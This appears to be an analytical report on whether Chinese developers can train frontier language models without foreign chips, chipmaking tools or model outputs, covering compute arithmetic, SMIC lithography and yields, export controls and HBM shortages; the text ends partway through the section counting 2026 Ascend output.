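# Can China Train Frontier Language Models Independently? Chips, Data and Censorship as Constraints

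## What a frontier model needs, and the 2023 claim that China could not build one

A large language model is a program that learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. It can then answer questions, write software and use other programs to carry out long tasks. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, build them, and Chinese companies are now some months behind. Since October 2022 the US government has required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Chinese government, meanwhile, holds developers responsible for their models' output on politics. American executives and officials often cite Chinese competition as the reason the United States should not slow its own AI development. The strength of that argument depends partly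 on whether Chinese developers could train a frontier model without foreign help, and on what holds them back most.

DeepSeek, the best known of these developers abroad, belongs to High-Flyer, a trading firm in Hangzhou. Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* also covers four other developers and their models: the internet companies Alibaba (Qwen) and Baidu (ERNIE), and the start-ups Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). Tencent, ByteDance and the start-up MiniMax train large models too. Most of these developers release open-weight models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and run. These developers have usually used chips from Nvidia, an American company. Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. Cambricon designs competing chips, SMIC makes chips that other firms design, and CXMT makes memory.

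### Inputs and stages

Lists of what a developer needs to train a frontier model differ only a little. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a brief from MERICS, a China research institute in Berlin, lists hardware, talent, data and capital, and an essay in the journal American Affairs adds energy. Chips do the arithmetic. The data is text, code and images, mostly from the web, plus examples that people write for training. Engineers design the model and keep thousands of chips busy at once, and electricity runs the chips and cools them. Money buys all of this, but export controls stop Chinese developers from buying Nvidia's best chips as freely as American developers can.

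Engineers and electricity seldom come up as China's weak points. MERICS cites a finding that China had by some measures overtaken the United States as a source of the best AI researchers, and describes a state plan to move data processing to the country's west, where land and power are cheaper. According to *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped*, DeepSeek relies on engineers trained in China and on hedge-fund money with no conditions attached. The argument is mostly about chips, data, and censorship rules, which can make the inputs less useful.

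Developers use these inputs in stages. They first collect raw text, remove duplicates and harmful material, and put the rest into a form from which a model can learn. Next, in pre-training, they train the model on the whole collection, adjusting its parameters to predict each successive token (a word or piece of a word). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies pre-training as especially sensitive to policies on computing and data because it uses so much of both.

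Post-training then shapes what the model does with what it has learned. DeepSeek's report on its 2026 model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes one method. The company turned the pre-trained model into separate specialists for mathematics, coding, following instructions and working as an agent. It trained each specialist first on good examples from its field and then through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. Finally, DeepSeek trained a single model to imitate all the specialists. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and in this case DeepSeek had made all the models itself.

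The last stage, serving users, continues for as long as the model has customers and uses the same kind of chips as training. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and had to stop taking new subscriptions because it lacked computing capacity, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. A company in that position has to choose between using its chips to serve existing customers and using them to train its next model.

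### How much compute a training run takes

Compute, the amount of calculation available, can be counted in chips or in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). A simple rule gives the operations that pre-training needs:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rule goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four more. Serving a user needs only the forward pass, or about 2N operations per token.

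DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. N is therefore 49 billion, the number of parameters active for each token. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations (6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion). Moonshot's Kimi K3 activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, so each token takes more than twice as much compute, in both training and use.

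How many chips this takes depends on utilisation, the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a real run achieves. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 percent for pre-training on the H800. Nvidia made this chip for the Chinese market, with the same rated speed as its H100 but slower connections between chips. At that utilisation, 10,000 H800s would need 32 to 76 days for a run of DeepSeek's size. At two dollars per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $16 million to $36 million.

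Those sums are surprisingly small, but they are too low for two reasons. The rule leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates tokens to one another. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect it because their models read about a thousand tokens at a time, whereas DeepSeek's reads up to a million. More important, the rule covers one successful run and none of the work that led up to it. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which the final runs of released models took just under 10 percent. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. From stock-market filings they found that Z.ai had spent $216 million over twelve months and MiniMax $141 million, with final runs taking about 12 and 23 percent. So the two Chinese start-ups had roughly a twenty-fifth to a thirty-fifth of OpenAI's budget. A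 follower may not need as much, since it can read what the leaders publish and skip their failed experiments. In that case final runs should take a larger share of its spending. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu rightly decline to conclude much from three companies.

### Binding constraints

A developer can be short of several inputs and still gain almost nothing from more of most of them. The binding constraint is the input that would improve its results most if it had more of it, given what it has of the others.

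Suppose a company has 30 trillion tokens of good text and enough chips for 6 × 10^24 operations before its deadline. By the rule, it can train a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Another 10 trillion tokens would be worth nothing to it unless they were better than the old ones, because it already lacks the compute to use two-thirds of its text. The company is limited by compute, and if it doubles its chips, it can train the same model on 20 trillion tokens, or a model twice the size on 10 trillion. A company with ten times the chips and only 10 trillion tokens is limited by data instead. It can build a bigger model or read the same text again, with diminishing returns, so fresh data would be valuable to it. Kaplan and colleagues found that model size, data and compute each improved performance in a regular way, but only "when not bottlenecked by the other two".

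Developers do this arithmetic before they start training. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a South Korean team with about four months and a fixed computing budget used that budget to work out how large a model to build and how many tokens to train it on. Huawei's PanGu-α, a Chinese model from 2021, had too little computation for its size, so more text would not have helped it. Ding and Xiao (2023) report in *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* that the PanGu team stopped training the model, which had some 200 billion parameters, after only 40 billion tokens. It was larger than OpenAI's GPT-3 but had received about a fifth of the computation.

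More efficient training can also partly make up for a shortage of chips. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," and said this had pushed the company towards research and efficiency (Fortune, 2026). Moonshot says Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2. For training one model, that is close to having 2.5 times as many chips. But American developers also look for such gains, and can apply them to many more chips.

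### Three kinds of independence

"Independent" can mean three things here, and a model may qualify on one count and fail on another.

- **No foreign chips.** The developer trains on processors of Chinese make, such as Huawei's Ascend, and neither buys, smuggles nor rents Nvidia's.
- **No foreign chipmaking tools.** The factories that made those processors and their memory did so without Dutch, Japanese or American machines. This is much harder, and a chip with a Chinese name on it may well fail the test.
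- **No outputs of foreign models.** The developer did not train on text that American models had generated.

A company that trained its model on Ascend chips made with Dutch machines, using answers from an American chatbot, would be independent only in the first sense. Another might train only on Nvidia chips but use no foreign model's output. Nearly every developer in the world also depends, more loosely, on published research and free software from abroad.

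### The argument of 2023

In the spring of 2023, China looked far behind. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and GPT-4 in March. Baidu responded that same month with Ernie Bot, at a launch event that consisted of prerecorded clips. Readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many participants worry about the dangers of AI, debated the claim that the United States and China were not in a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what human minds do), because China had neither the means nor the wish to compete.

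The claim that China lacked the means to build a frontier model rested on chips. Proponents argued that more compute was the surest way to a better model, and that this required data-centre processors, which China could not make. After October 2022 it could not import the best ones either. The Netherlands and Japan had joined the United States in restricting exports of chipmaking tools. China's state chip programmes had disappointed since the 1990s, and in 2022 Beijing had begun to investigate the officials who ran the latest one. Proponents concluded that the gap would only widen. They conceded that the controls had done little harm so far, because Chinese firms could still buy the H800, but they expected the slow connections between these chips to become a handicap once models grew much larger.

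The claim that China did not want a frontier model was based on censorship. Nobody knew how to make a language model reliably avoid a subject, so any powerful model would eventually mention the Tiananmen Square massacre or something equally forbidden. Draft rules of April 2023 barred generated content that subverted state power. Developers would have to keep their models weak, or release a strong one and see the state shut it down. On this view, the Communist Party wanted narrow, obedient systems for surveillance and had no use for general ones, so American companies that were hurrying because of China had no reason to hurry and should stop.

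There was evidence for the chip premise, though it conflated two claims, that China could not make the chips and that it could not get access to them. The censorship premise relied on an unstated assumption that the state would ban any model it could not control perfectly. Yet Beijing had for years tolerated social media platforms whose filters missed some prohibited content.

Some readers immediately objected that China could make up in quantity what its chips lacked in quality, since it had built 162 of the world's 500 largest supercomputers. Defenders replied that most of these probably dated from before the controls. Other readers said a Chinese company could rent a data centre abroad, as developers in Abu Dhabi had done to train their Falcon model. Some pointed out that the controls matter little if their effects are slow and the decisive years come soon. The strongest objection came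 from a commenter who accepted the premises but rejected the conclusion. This commenter agreed that China would lose a race under the conditions of the time, but saw no reason to think it would stop advancing if the Americans did.

Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) made a more careful version of the case that June in *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, published in Foreign Affairs. They were answering people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had warned the Senate that regulation might let China get ahead. They held that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months", and the Chinese researchers they had spoken to put the lag at two or three years or more. On chips, they had counted 17 Chinese models that used Nvidia hardware and three that used Chinese hardware, though they noted that renting American chips through cloud companies was still legal. On data, the April draft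 would have made developers verify the truth of their training material, a heavy burden in a field that depends on text scraped from the web. On censorship, one Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not even count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989. The available methods of restraint were crude, so a model that avoided every forbidden subject would also refuse many harmless requests.

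Toner, Xiao and Ding also thought that Chinese laboratories relied on foreign research and would slow down if the leaders did. Their conclusion was more modest than the one on LessWrong. They argued that the United States could regulate AI without handing the lead to China, and that Chinese developers might yet "turn a corner". Their estimate of the lag seems at odds with an April study in which Ding and Xiao judged the best Chinese models to be "not far behind" Western ones. But that study covered models from 2020 to 2022 and used parameter counts as a rough guide to quality, a method they criticised in the June essay. ChatGPT had also raised the standard in the meantime.

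The predictions that Chinese models would stay years behind or fall further back, and that the state would block powerful ones, have proved wrong. The prediction that China would struggle to make advanced chips has been much more accurate.

People still disagree about what went wrong. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a later post on LessWrong, lists the forum's bad forecasts, including the claim that China had neither resources nor interest. One reply argued that both premises are still true, because China lacks compute and the party prizes control, and asked whether anyone had ever denied that China could follow fast. Some people had, by claiming that the gap could only widen. But the reply is right that China was short of chips, and Chinese developers stayed close despite the shortage.

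## Making the processor: lithography and yield

The shortage starts with the logic die, the piece of silicon in an AI chip that does the arithmetic. Huawei can design a good one, but making it in quantity is harder because Chinese factories use foreign machines and cannot buy the best ones.

Engineers lay out the die's billions of transistors (tiny switches) with software mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, all based in the United States. A factory, or fab, then builds copies of the die in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimetres across. For each layer, the fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light strikes it. A lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist through a mask, which works like a stencil. The fab washes part of the resist away, etches the pattern into the material underneath and deposits the material for the next layer.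 After dozens of layers, it tests the dies and cuts up the wafer, and a packaging plant mounts the working dies next to their memory.

China's dependence on foreign companies varies along this chain. China is strong in packaging because foreign chip companies have sent that work to Chinese firms such as JCET for decades. In etching and deposition, the established suppliers are American companies and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Chinese machines are at or near the standard that advanced chips require, according to the ChinaTalk newsletter article *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, but China could not quickly build enough of them to replace the foreign ones. China is weaker in materials. Its suppliers hold under 1 percent of the market for the photoresist that the most advanced machines in China need, according to James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first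 domestic immersion DUV*. China is weakest in lithography, where nearly every machine that matters comes from one Dutch company, ASML.

### Several exposures instead of one

A short formula gives the finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

In the resolution formula R = k₁λ/NA, R is half the smallest distance a machine can print from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k₁ depends on the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, called immersion machines, use 193-nanometre light and hold a film of water between lens and wafer. The water raises NA to 1.35, which puts the limit at about 36 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines have an NA of only 0.33, but their 13.5-nanometre light lowers the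 limit to about 10 nanometres. Fabs work somewhat above both limits. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China.

SMIC gets around the limit with multipatterning. Suppose a layer needs lines 40 nanometres apart, so that R is 20. An immersion machine cannot print them all at once, but it can print every second line, 80 nanometres apart, and then print the rest from a second mask. Another method starts with temporary lines. The fab grows a thin film on both sides of each line and removes the original, which turns one line into two, and repeating the process gives four. According to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), one exposure is enough in practice for chips of the 28 nm class, and multipatterning extends the same machines to 7 nm. These labels are names for generations of process and no longer measure anything on the chip.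 TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, also used multipatterning to produce its first 7 nm chips in 2018, before it turned to EUV.

Printing a layer in several passes is expensive. Each extra pass needs its own mask and another round of coating, exposure and etching. A machine that exposes 240 wafers an hour completes only 80 an hour on a layer that takes three passes, so the fab needs three times as many machines for the same output. Each pass must also line up with the last to within a few nanometres, and each is another chance to ruin a die. If each pass leaves 99 percent of dies unharmed, 90 percent survive ten layers printed in one pass each, but only 74 percent survive ten layers printed in three passes each.

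### Half the density, half an H100

A 2026 report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, the process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this roughly two-to-one lead until 2030. SMIC's next process, N+4, should be about 20 percent denser than N+3, at 137 million, and Huawei will probably use it for the Ascend 970 in late 2028. TSMC aims to be making 1.6 nm-class chips by then and to follow with a 1.4 nm process in 2029. SMIC also plans an N+5 process, but Epoch AI does not expect the company to get past the equivalent of 5 nm this decade.

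Density is one reason why Huawei's chips are slow. Its flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, roughly half as many as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. The better of its two versions, the 950DT, reads its memory about as fast as an H100. On four-bit numbers, the 950 performs 2,000 trillion operations a second, while Nvidia's 2025 chip, the B300, performs 13,500 trillion. The 950DT has half the B300's memory speed. If the 950DT costs $20,000 and the B300 $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 provides only about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the same memory speed per dollar. Huawei has not published a price for the 950DT. The gap in speed should reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Epoch AI expects the 970 to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024.

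### Why Huawei shrank its dies

Part of the B300's advantage is size. It has two dies of about 850 square millimetres each, which is about as large as a lithography machine can print. Huawei has moved to smaller dies. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two of about 665 square millimetres, and the 950 has two of about 400.

The likely reason is yield, the share of dies that work. The simplest model of it is

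Y = exp(−D × A)

where D is the average number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. The model assumes that defects fall at random and that a single one kills a die. SMIC does not publish its defect density, but 0.3 will do as an illustration:

| | 665 mm² die | 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| Average defects per die | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Yield | 14% | 30% |
| Whole dies on a 300 mm wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
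| Working dies per wafer | about 11 | about 43 |

Each chip takes two dies, so a wafer gives five chips of the old size or twenty-one of the new. The new chips are smaller, but the total area of working silicon per wafer still more than doubles. Real yields are higher than the model's because designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest, but large dies still lose more to defects. Huawei could accept large dies in the 910C because TSMC had made many of them, which Huawei obtained despite the export controls. For the 950 it relies much more on SMIC.

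SMIC's true yields are hard to establish. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reports of yields below 50 percent on its 7 nm process, against 90 percent for TSMC. Such figures are hard to interpret without a die size. A 50 percent yield on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip implies 0.5 defects per square centimetre, which would leave few working AI chips, while the same yield on a 665-square-millimetre die implies only 0.1, which would be respectable.

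Smaller dies also make a weaker chip. From the specifications Blablová and Rahman list, the 910C has about three-quarters of the H100's speed on sixteen-bit numbers. The 950 has half the H100's speed on eight-bit numbers. Relative to the H100, the usual benchmark, the 950 is therefore weaker than the 910C, the flagship it replaces. A developer who can work in eight bits can recover the loss, because the 910C does not support that format natively.

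SMIC can increase its output more easily than it can improve its chips. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) forecasts that its capacity for chips of 7 nm and below will grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls this forecast conservative. Ascend dies would need at most 20,000 of those wafers a month. At the defect density in the table, that many wafers would yield about ten million of the smaller dies a year, enough for five million Ascend 950s. This is several times as many as Huawei has the memory to finish and sell. SMIC has given most of its advanced capacity to phone chips, which are more profitable because they are small. Huawei is also building its own fabs, and it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022.

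### Controls on the machines

Most of the equipment in these fabs is foreign, and much of it arrived legally. The Netherlands has tightened its 2023 controls several times, but Patel and colleagues found that Dutch and Japanese rules tend to follow American ones six months later, if at all, and that Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of machines. In September 2025 ASML could still sell its NXT:1980, an immersion machine that can make 7 nm chips, to Chinese customers, including some SMIC sites.

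Servicing is another gap. American toolmakers are barred from maintaining equipment in China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are not, and they keep full-time staff there to calibrate machines and replace parts. When ChinaTalk examined the US equipment rules in 2026, Washington had not substantively changed them since December 2024.

Members of both houses of Congress introduced a bill that April, the MATCH Act, to close both gaps. According to its sponsors' summary, Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, it would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and cut off exports and servicing to every fab that SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and two other companies run. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching rules before the United States imposed its own on their companies, citing the American technology that their machines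 contain or depend on. The bill no longer includes an early ban on one kind of etching tool, Tom's Hardware reported.

Nobody knows how much a servicing ban would hurt. Some experts told ChinaTalk that the machines would stop working within a year. ChinaTalk itself expects less disruption, because ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly employ Chinese engineers in China, and SMIC could hire them. Parts are a harder problem. DUV machines wear out their lasers, and the replacements come from Cymer, which ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. The bill leaves unclear whether those firms could keep supplying them. If they could not, RSLaser, a Beijing company, might fill the gap. ChinaTalk's scepticism about the ban seems reasonable for etching and deposition, where Chinese machines could take over in time. Lithography has no such fallback, and ChinaTalk concedes that losing ASML's machines might end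 advanced chipmaking in China for some years.

The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill. China accounted for roughly 16 percent of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026 (The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the proposal went "way too far" and that he would ask Washington not to enforce it if it passed (Stan, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, 2026). Supporters want to attach the proposal to the annual defence bill. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, considers the proposal too broad as drafted and thinks it may slip to next year.

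### China's own machines

In July 2026 a Shanghai company, Aishengna, delivered China's first five domestically made immersion DUV machines. *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that the machines are 28 nm class and that fabs have begun testing them. The plan is for about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027, compared with ASML's 130 a year (James, 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*), so Reuters overstated the scale when, citing one source, it called this mass production. A news summary on the Euronext stock exchange's website adds that the machines still lag in performance and reliability. SMIC had earlier tested a machine from another Chinese maker, Yuliangsheng. Tom's Hardware compared that machine to an ASML model generations behind the one ASML developed for 7 nm work.

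EUV is further off. In December 2025, a Reuters investigation described a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* reports that a team including former ASML engineers finished it early that year by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, and that it filled nearly a whole factory floor. The team used parts from older ASML systems. The government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). By August 2026, it had produced no working chips.

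In October 2026 a start-up, Langdao Silex, showed an EUV light source. It said that 90 percent of the components were Chinese and that mass production was three to five years away. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives the source's power as 15 watts, while ASML's production machines use 250 watts or more. Since the resist needs a fixed dose of light, each exposure would take about seventeen times as long as with a 250-watt source, too slow for a fab to make money. The machine also needs extremely precise mirrors. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China would have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, said he had yet to hear of a fab using in mass production a DUV machine that China had announced a few years earlier. He suspected that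 such announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls were pointless.

### Stacking the logic

If SMIC cannot print smaller transistors, Huawei can still put more of them in each chip. Huawei plans to double the Ascend's performance with each of the next two generations, a fourfold gain by 2028. The N+4 process provides only a 1.2-fold gain. Most of the remaining 3.3-fold gain will have to come from larger dies or more dies per chip, which is expensive, as the yield formula shows.

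Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which places one layer of logic on top of another. The factory makes two dies, polishes them and joins them face to face so that their copper contacts fuse, a technique called hybrid bonding. The transistors stay the same size, but each square millimetre of chip area can hold up to twice as many, and some signals travel a short distance between the layers instead of along a long wire across the die. Huawei is trying this first on phone chips. For its 2026 model, it reports 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre and, depending on the setting, either 41 percent less power use or a 13 percent higher clock speed. It hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

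The plan suits China's circumstances. The memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, and most of the bonding tools are outside the export controls. But AI chips are harder to stack than phone chips. A phone chip gives off perhaps 10 watts and an AI chip hundreds, and a layer in the middle of a stack is hard to cool. AI chips are also larger, which lowers yield. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone dies are good, but at the same defect density only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would be. If dies are stacked in pairs at random, about half of the phone chips work but only about 1 percent of the large ones do. Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones would avoid most of that loss, but LogicFolding depends mainly on machines that bond whole wafers, including the bad dies. Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend until 2030, while Nvidia expects to ship stacked logic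 in 2028, on TSMC's 1.6 nm process.

### Faster or slower than forecast

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to have immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. The first Chinese machines shipped a month later. ChinaTechNews presented this as a refutation, but it is weak evidence against the forecast because five machines on trial are not commercial scale. Still, China's work on immersion machines has clearly got further than many outsiders supposed.

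A better argument for rapid progress is that yields improve with practice, even without new machines. If SMIC cut its defects from 0.3 to 0.1 per square centimetre, the yield of a 400-square-millimetre die would rise from 30 to 67 percent, and the same fabs would produce more than twice as many working dies. SMIC also has a stock of foreign tools, Huawei is adding fabs, and the state can cover losses that would stop a private company. Patel and colleagues note that the NXT:1980 could probably go beyond 7 nm if cost were no concern.

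The sceptics' case rests mainly on density and on how fast TSMC and Nvidia are advancing. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman wrote that Chinese chips were catching up, with the speed gap between the best Chinese and Western chips down from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. A year later Epoch AI, which had published their article, put the gap at nearly sevenfold and growing. Some of the difference arises because the earlier comparison used sixteen-bit numbers and the later one four-bit. But the earlier one also counted the 910C as Chinese, although many of its dies came from Taiwan.

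The optimists are probably right that China will make many more dies than it does now, but the sceptics are probably also right that each die will remain years behind Nvidia's, unless China develops an EUV machine early. ASML took about eighteen years to go from its first EUV prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips. A team with ASML's machines to copy and its former engineers to help should need less time, but it would have to finish in about a quarter of that time to affect the Ascend line before 2030.

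## Memory and total chip output

SMIC could have made enough logic dies in 2026 for several million Ascend chips, but Huawei was on course to finish only about 1.5 million. Huawei could not get enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside a logic die and supplies it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the world's HBM, and US rules have barred them from selling it to China since December 2024.

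### Why AI chips need fast memory

To generate one token, a language model has to read all its active parameters from memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 49 billion of them, which take up 49 gigabytes at one byte each. Huawei's Ascend 950DT reads 4 terabytes a second, enough for about 80 tokens. Each token also takes about 98 billion operations, and the chip can perform 1,000 trillion a second, enough for about 10,000 tokens. A chip that served one user at a time would therefore spend 99 percent of its time waiting for memory. The whole model is too big for one chip, but spreading it over many doesn't change this proportion.

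Serving many users together eases the memory limit because the chip can read a parameter once and use it for all of them. Reading a long prompt or a training text is efficient for the same reason. The model processes thousands of tokens in one pass, so the limit becomes the chip's logic rather than its memory. Slow memory matters most when the model generates text. This affects training as well as customer use because most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes to generating attempts at a task, as Patel and colleagues point out.

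Huawei has designed its chips around the HBM shortage. The cheaper version of the 950, the 950PR, reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the speed of the older 910C. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory that CXMT already made in quantity. Huawei sells the 950PR for processing prompts and keeps its HBM for the 950DT, which is meant for generating text and for training.

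### How a stack is made, and how it fails

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer thins each DRAM die to a few hundredths of a millimetre, etches vertical holes through it, fills them with copper and stacks eight or twelve dies. The stack sits next to the logic die on a slab of silicon that connects the two with thousands of short, tiny wires, so it can deliver far more data per second than memory on a circuit board.

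Thin dies warp and crack, heat strains the joints, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. The dies are also harder to make than ordinary DRAM because they are larger and have to perform better. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, assume that about 35 percent of CXMT's dies for an eight-layer stack pass their tests and that 70 percent of the stacks work, which gives an overall yield of about 25 percent. If every layer carries the same risk, a 70 percent success rate for eight layers implies about 95.6 percent for each layer. Only 59 percent of twelve-layer stacks would then work, and the overall yield would fall to about 20 percent. The leading manufacturers still crack dies in their newest twelve-layer products.

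### The December 2024 control and the stockpiles

On 2 December 2024 the US Commerce Department announced a ban on selling advanced HBM to China, with full compliance due on 31 December. According to Wang and colleagues, the ban covers every generation after HBM2 (HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4). Chinese buyers had expected it for months. Samsung had spare HBM because it had failed to win orders from Western AI chipmakers, and Patel and colleagues calculate that it shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. Including earlier shipments and other suppliers, China obtained 13 million foreign stacks, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C chips at eight stacks each.

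Huawei had also stockpiled logic dies. TSMC made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for it. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers through an intermediary, Sophgo. A teardown of the 910C found logic from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, so the chip was Chinese mainly in its design.

Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei would run out of TSMC dies within nine months and of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by the end of the year. They expected SMIC to make replacement dies, but saw no quick replacement for the memory. They forecast that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough HBM, but only 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone. In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

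Some foreign memory still reaches China. The ban covers HBM sold on its own, but when HBM is attached to a processor, whether the package needs a licence depends on how powerful the processor is. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report by the news site The Information on a scheme that exploits this rule. A smuggler designs a processor too weak for any data centre, packaging firms elsewhere in Asia attach Samsung or SK Hynix memory to it, and couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China. Workshops there melt the solder, remove the memory and throw the processor away. Many stacks crack along the way. A broker in Shenzhen said a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The account relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes, so it is better evidence of scarcity than of how much memory arrives.

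### CXMT and the choice of what to make

China's main hope of replacing this memory is CXMT, the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. The city government of Hefei supplied about 80 percent of the money for its first phase in 2016 and bore years of losses. CXMT began with patents and documents from Qimonda, a German company that went bankrupt in 2009, and later recruited engineers from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

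CXMT devotes very little of its capacity to HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025 it was processing about 265,000 wafers a month, only 5,000 of them for HBM. They expect the HBM figure to reach 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028, when total capacity should be about 500,000. One reason for the slow start is technical, and the other is that ordinary DRAM is more profitable. A worldwide shortage had pushed CXMT's operating margin to about 70 percent in early 2026, and a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM. The prospectus for CXMT's stock-market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the increase mainly because they think the state will insist on it.

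In June 2026, CXMT was reportedly still struggling to produce eight-layer HBM3 reliably. By October it had sent HBM3E samples to several Chinese chip designers and planned limited production within two months. According to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's HBM3E chips were usable, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix, and in tests CXMT's chips performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. Samsung was already expanding its sales of HBM4. A company would not normally start production at such a low yield, but CXMT's customers had few other suppliers.

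Smaller Chinese companies are also trying to make HBM. XMC is only beginning to increase its production, and Epoch AI assumes that it makes a tenth as much as CXMT. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) describes JHICC as working on HBM2 with older processes. Huawei is designing its own HBM with a data connection twice as wide as HBM4's, according to *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026). The wider connection could make up for slower memory dies, but Huawei has so far announced only a conference paper on the design, scheduled for February 2027.

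### Counting the Ascends of 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output by working out how many chips each source of memory can support.

The largest group is 750,000 of Huawei's 950PR chips, which need no HBM. This number comes from a press report of Huawei's plans, so half of the total depends on Huawei carrying out those plans.

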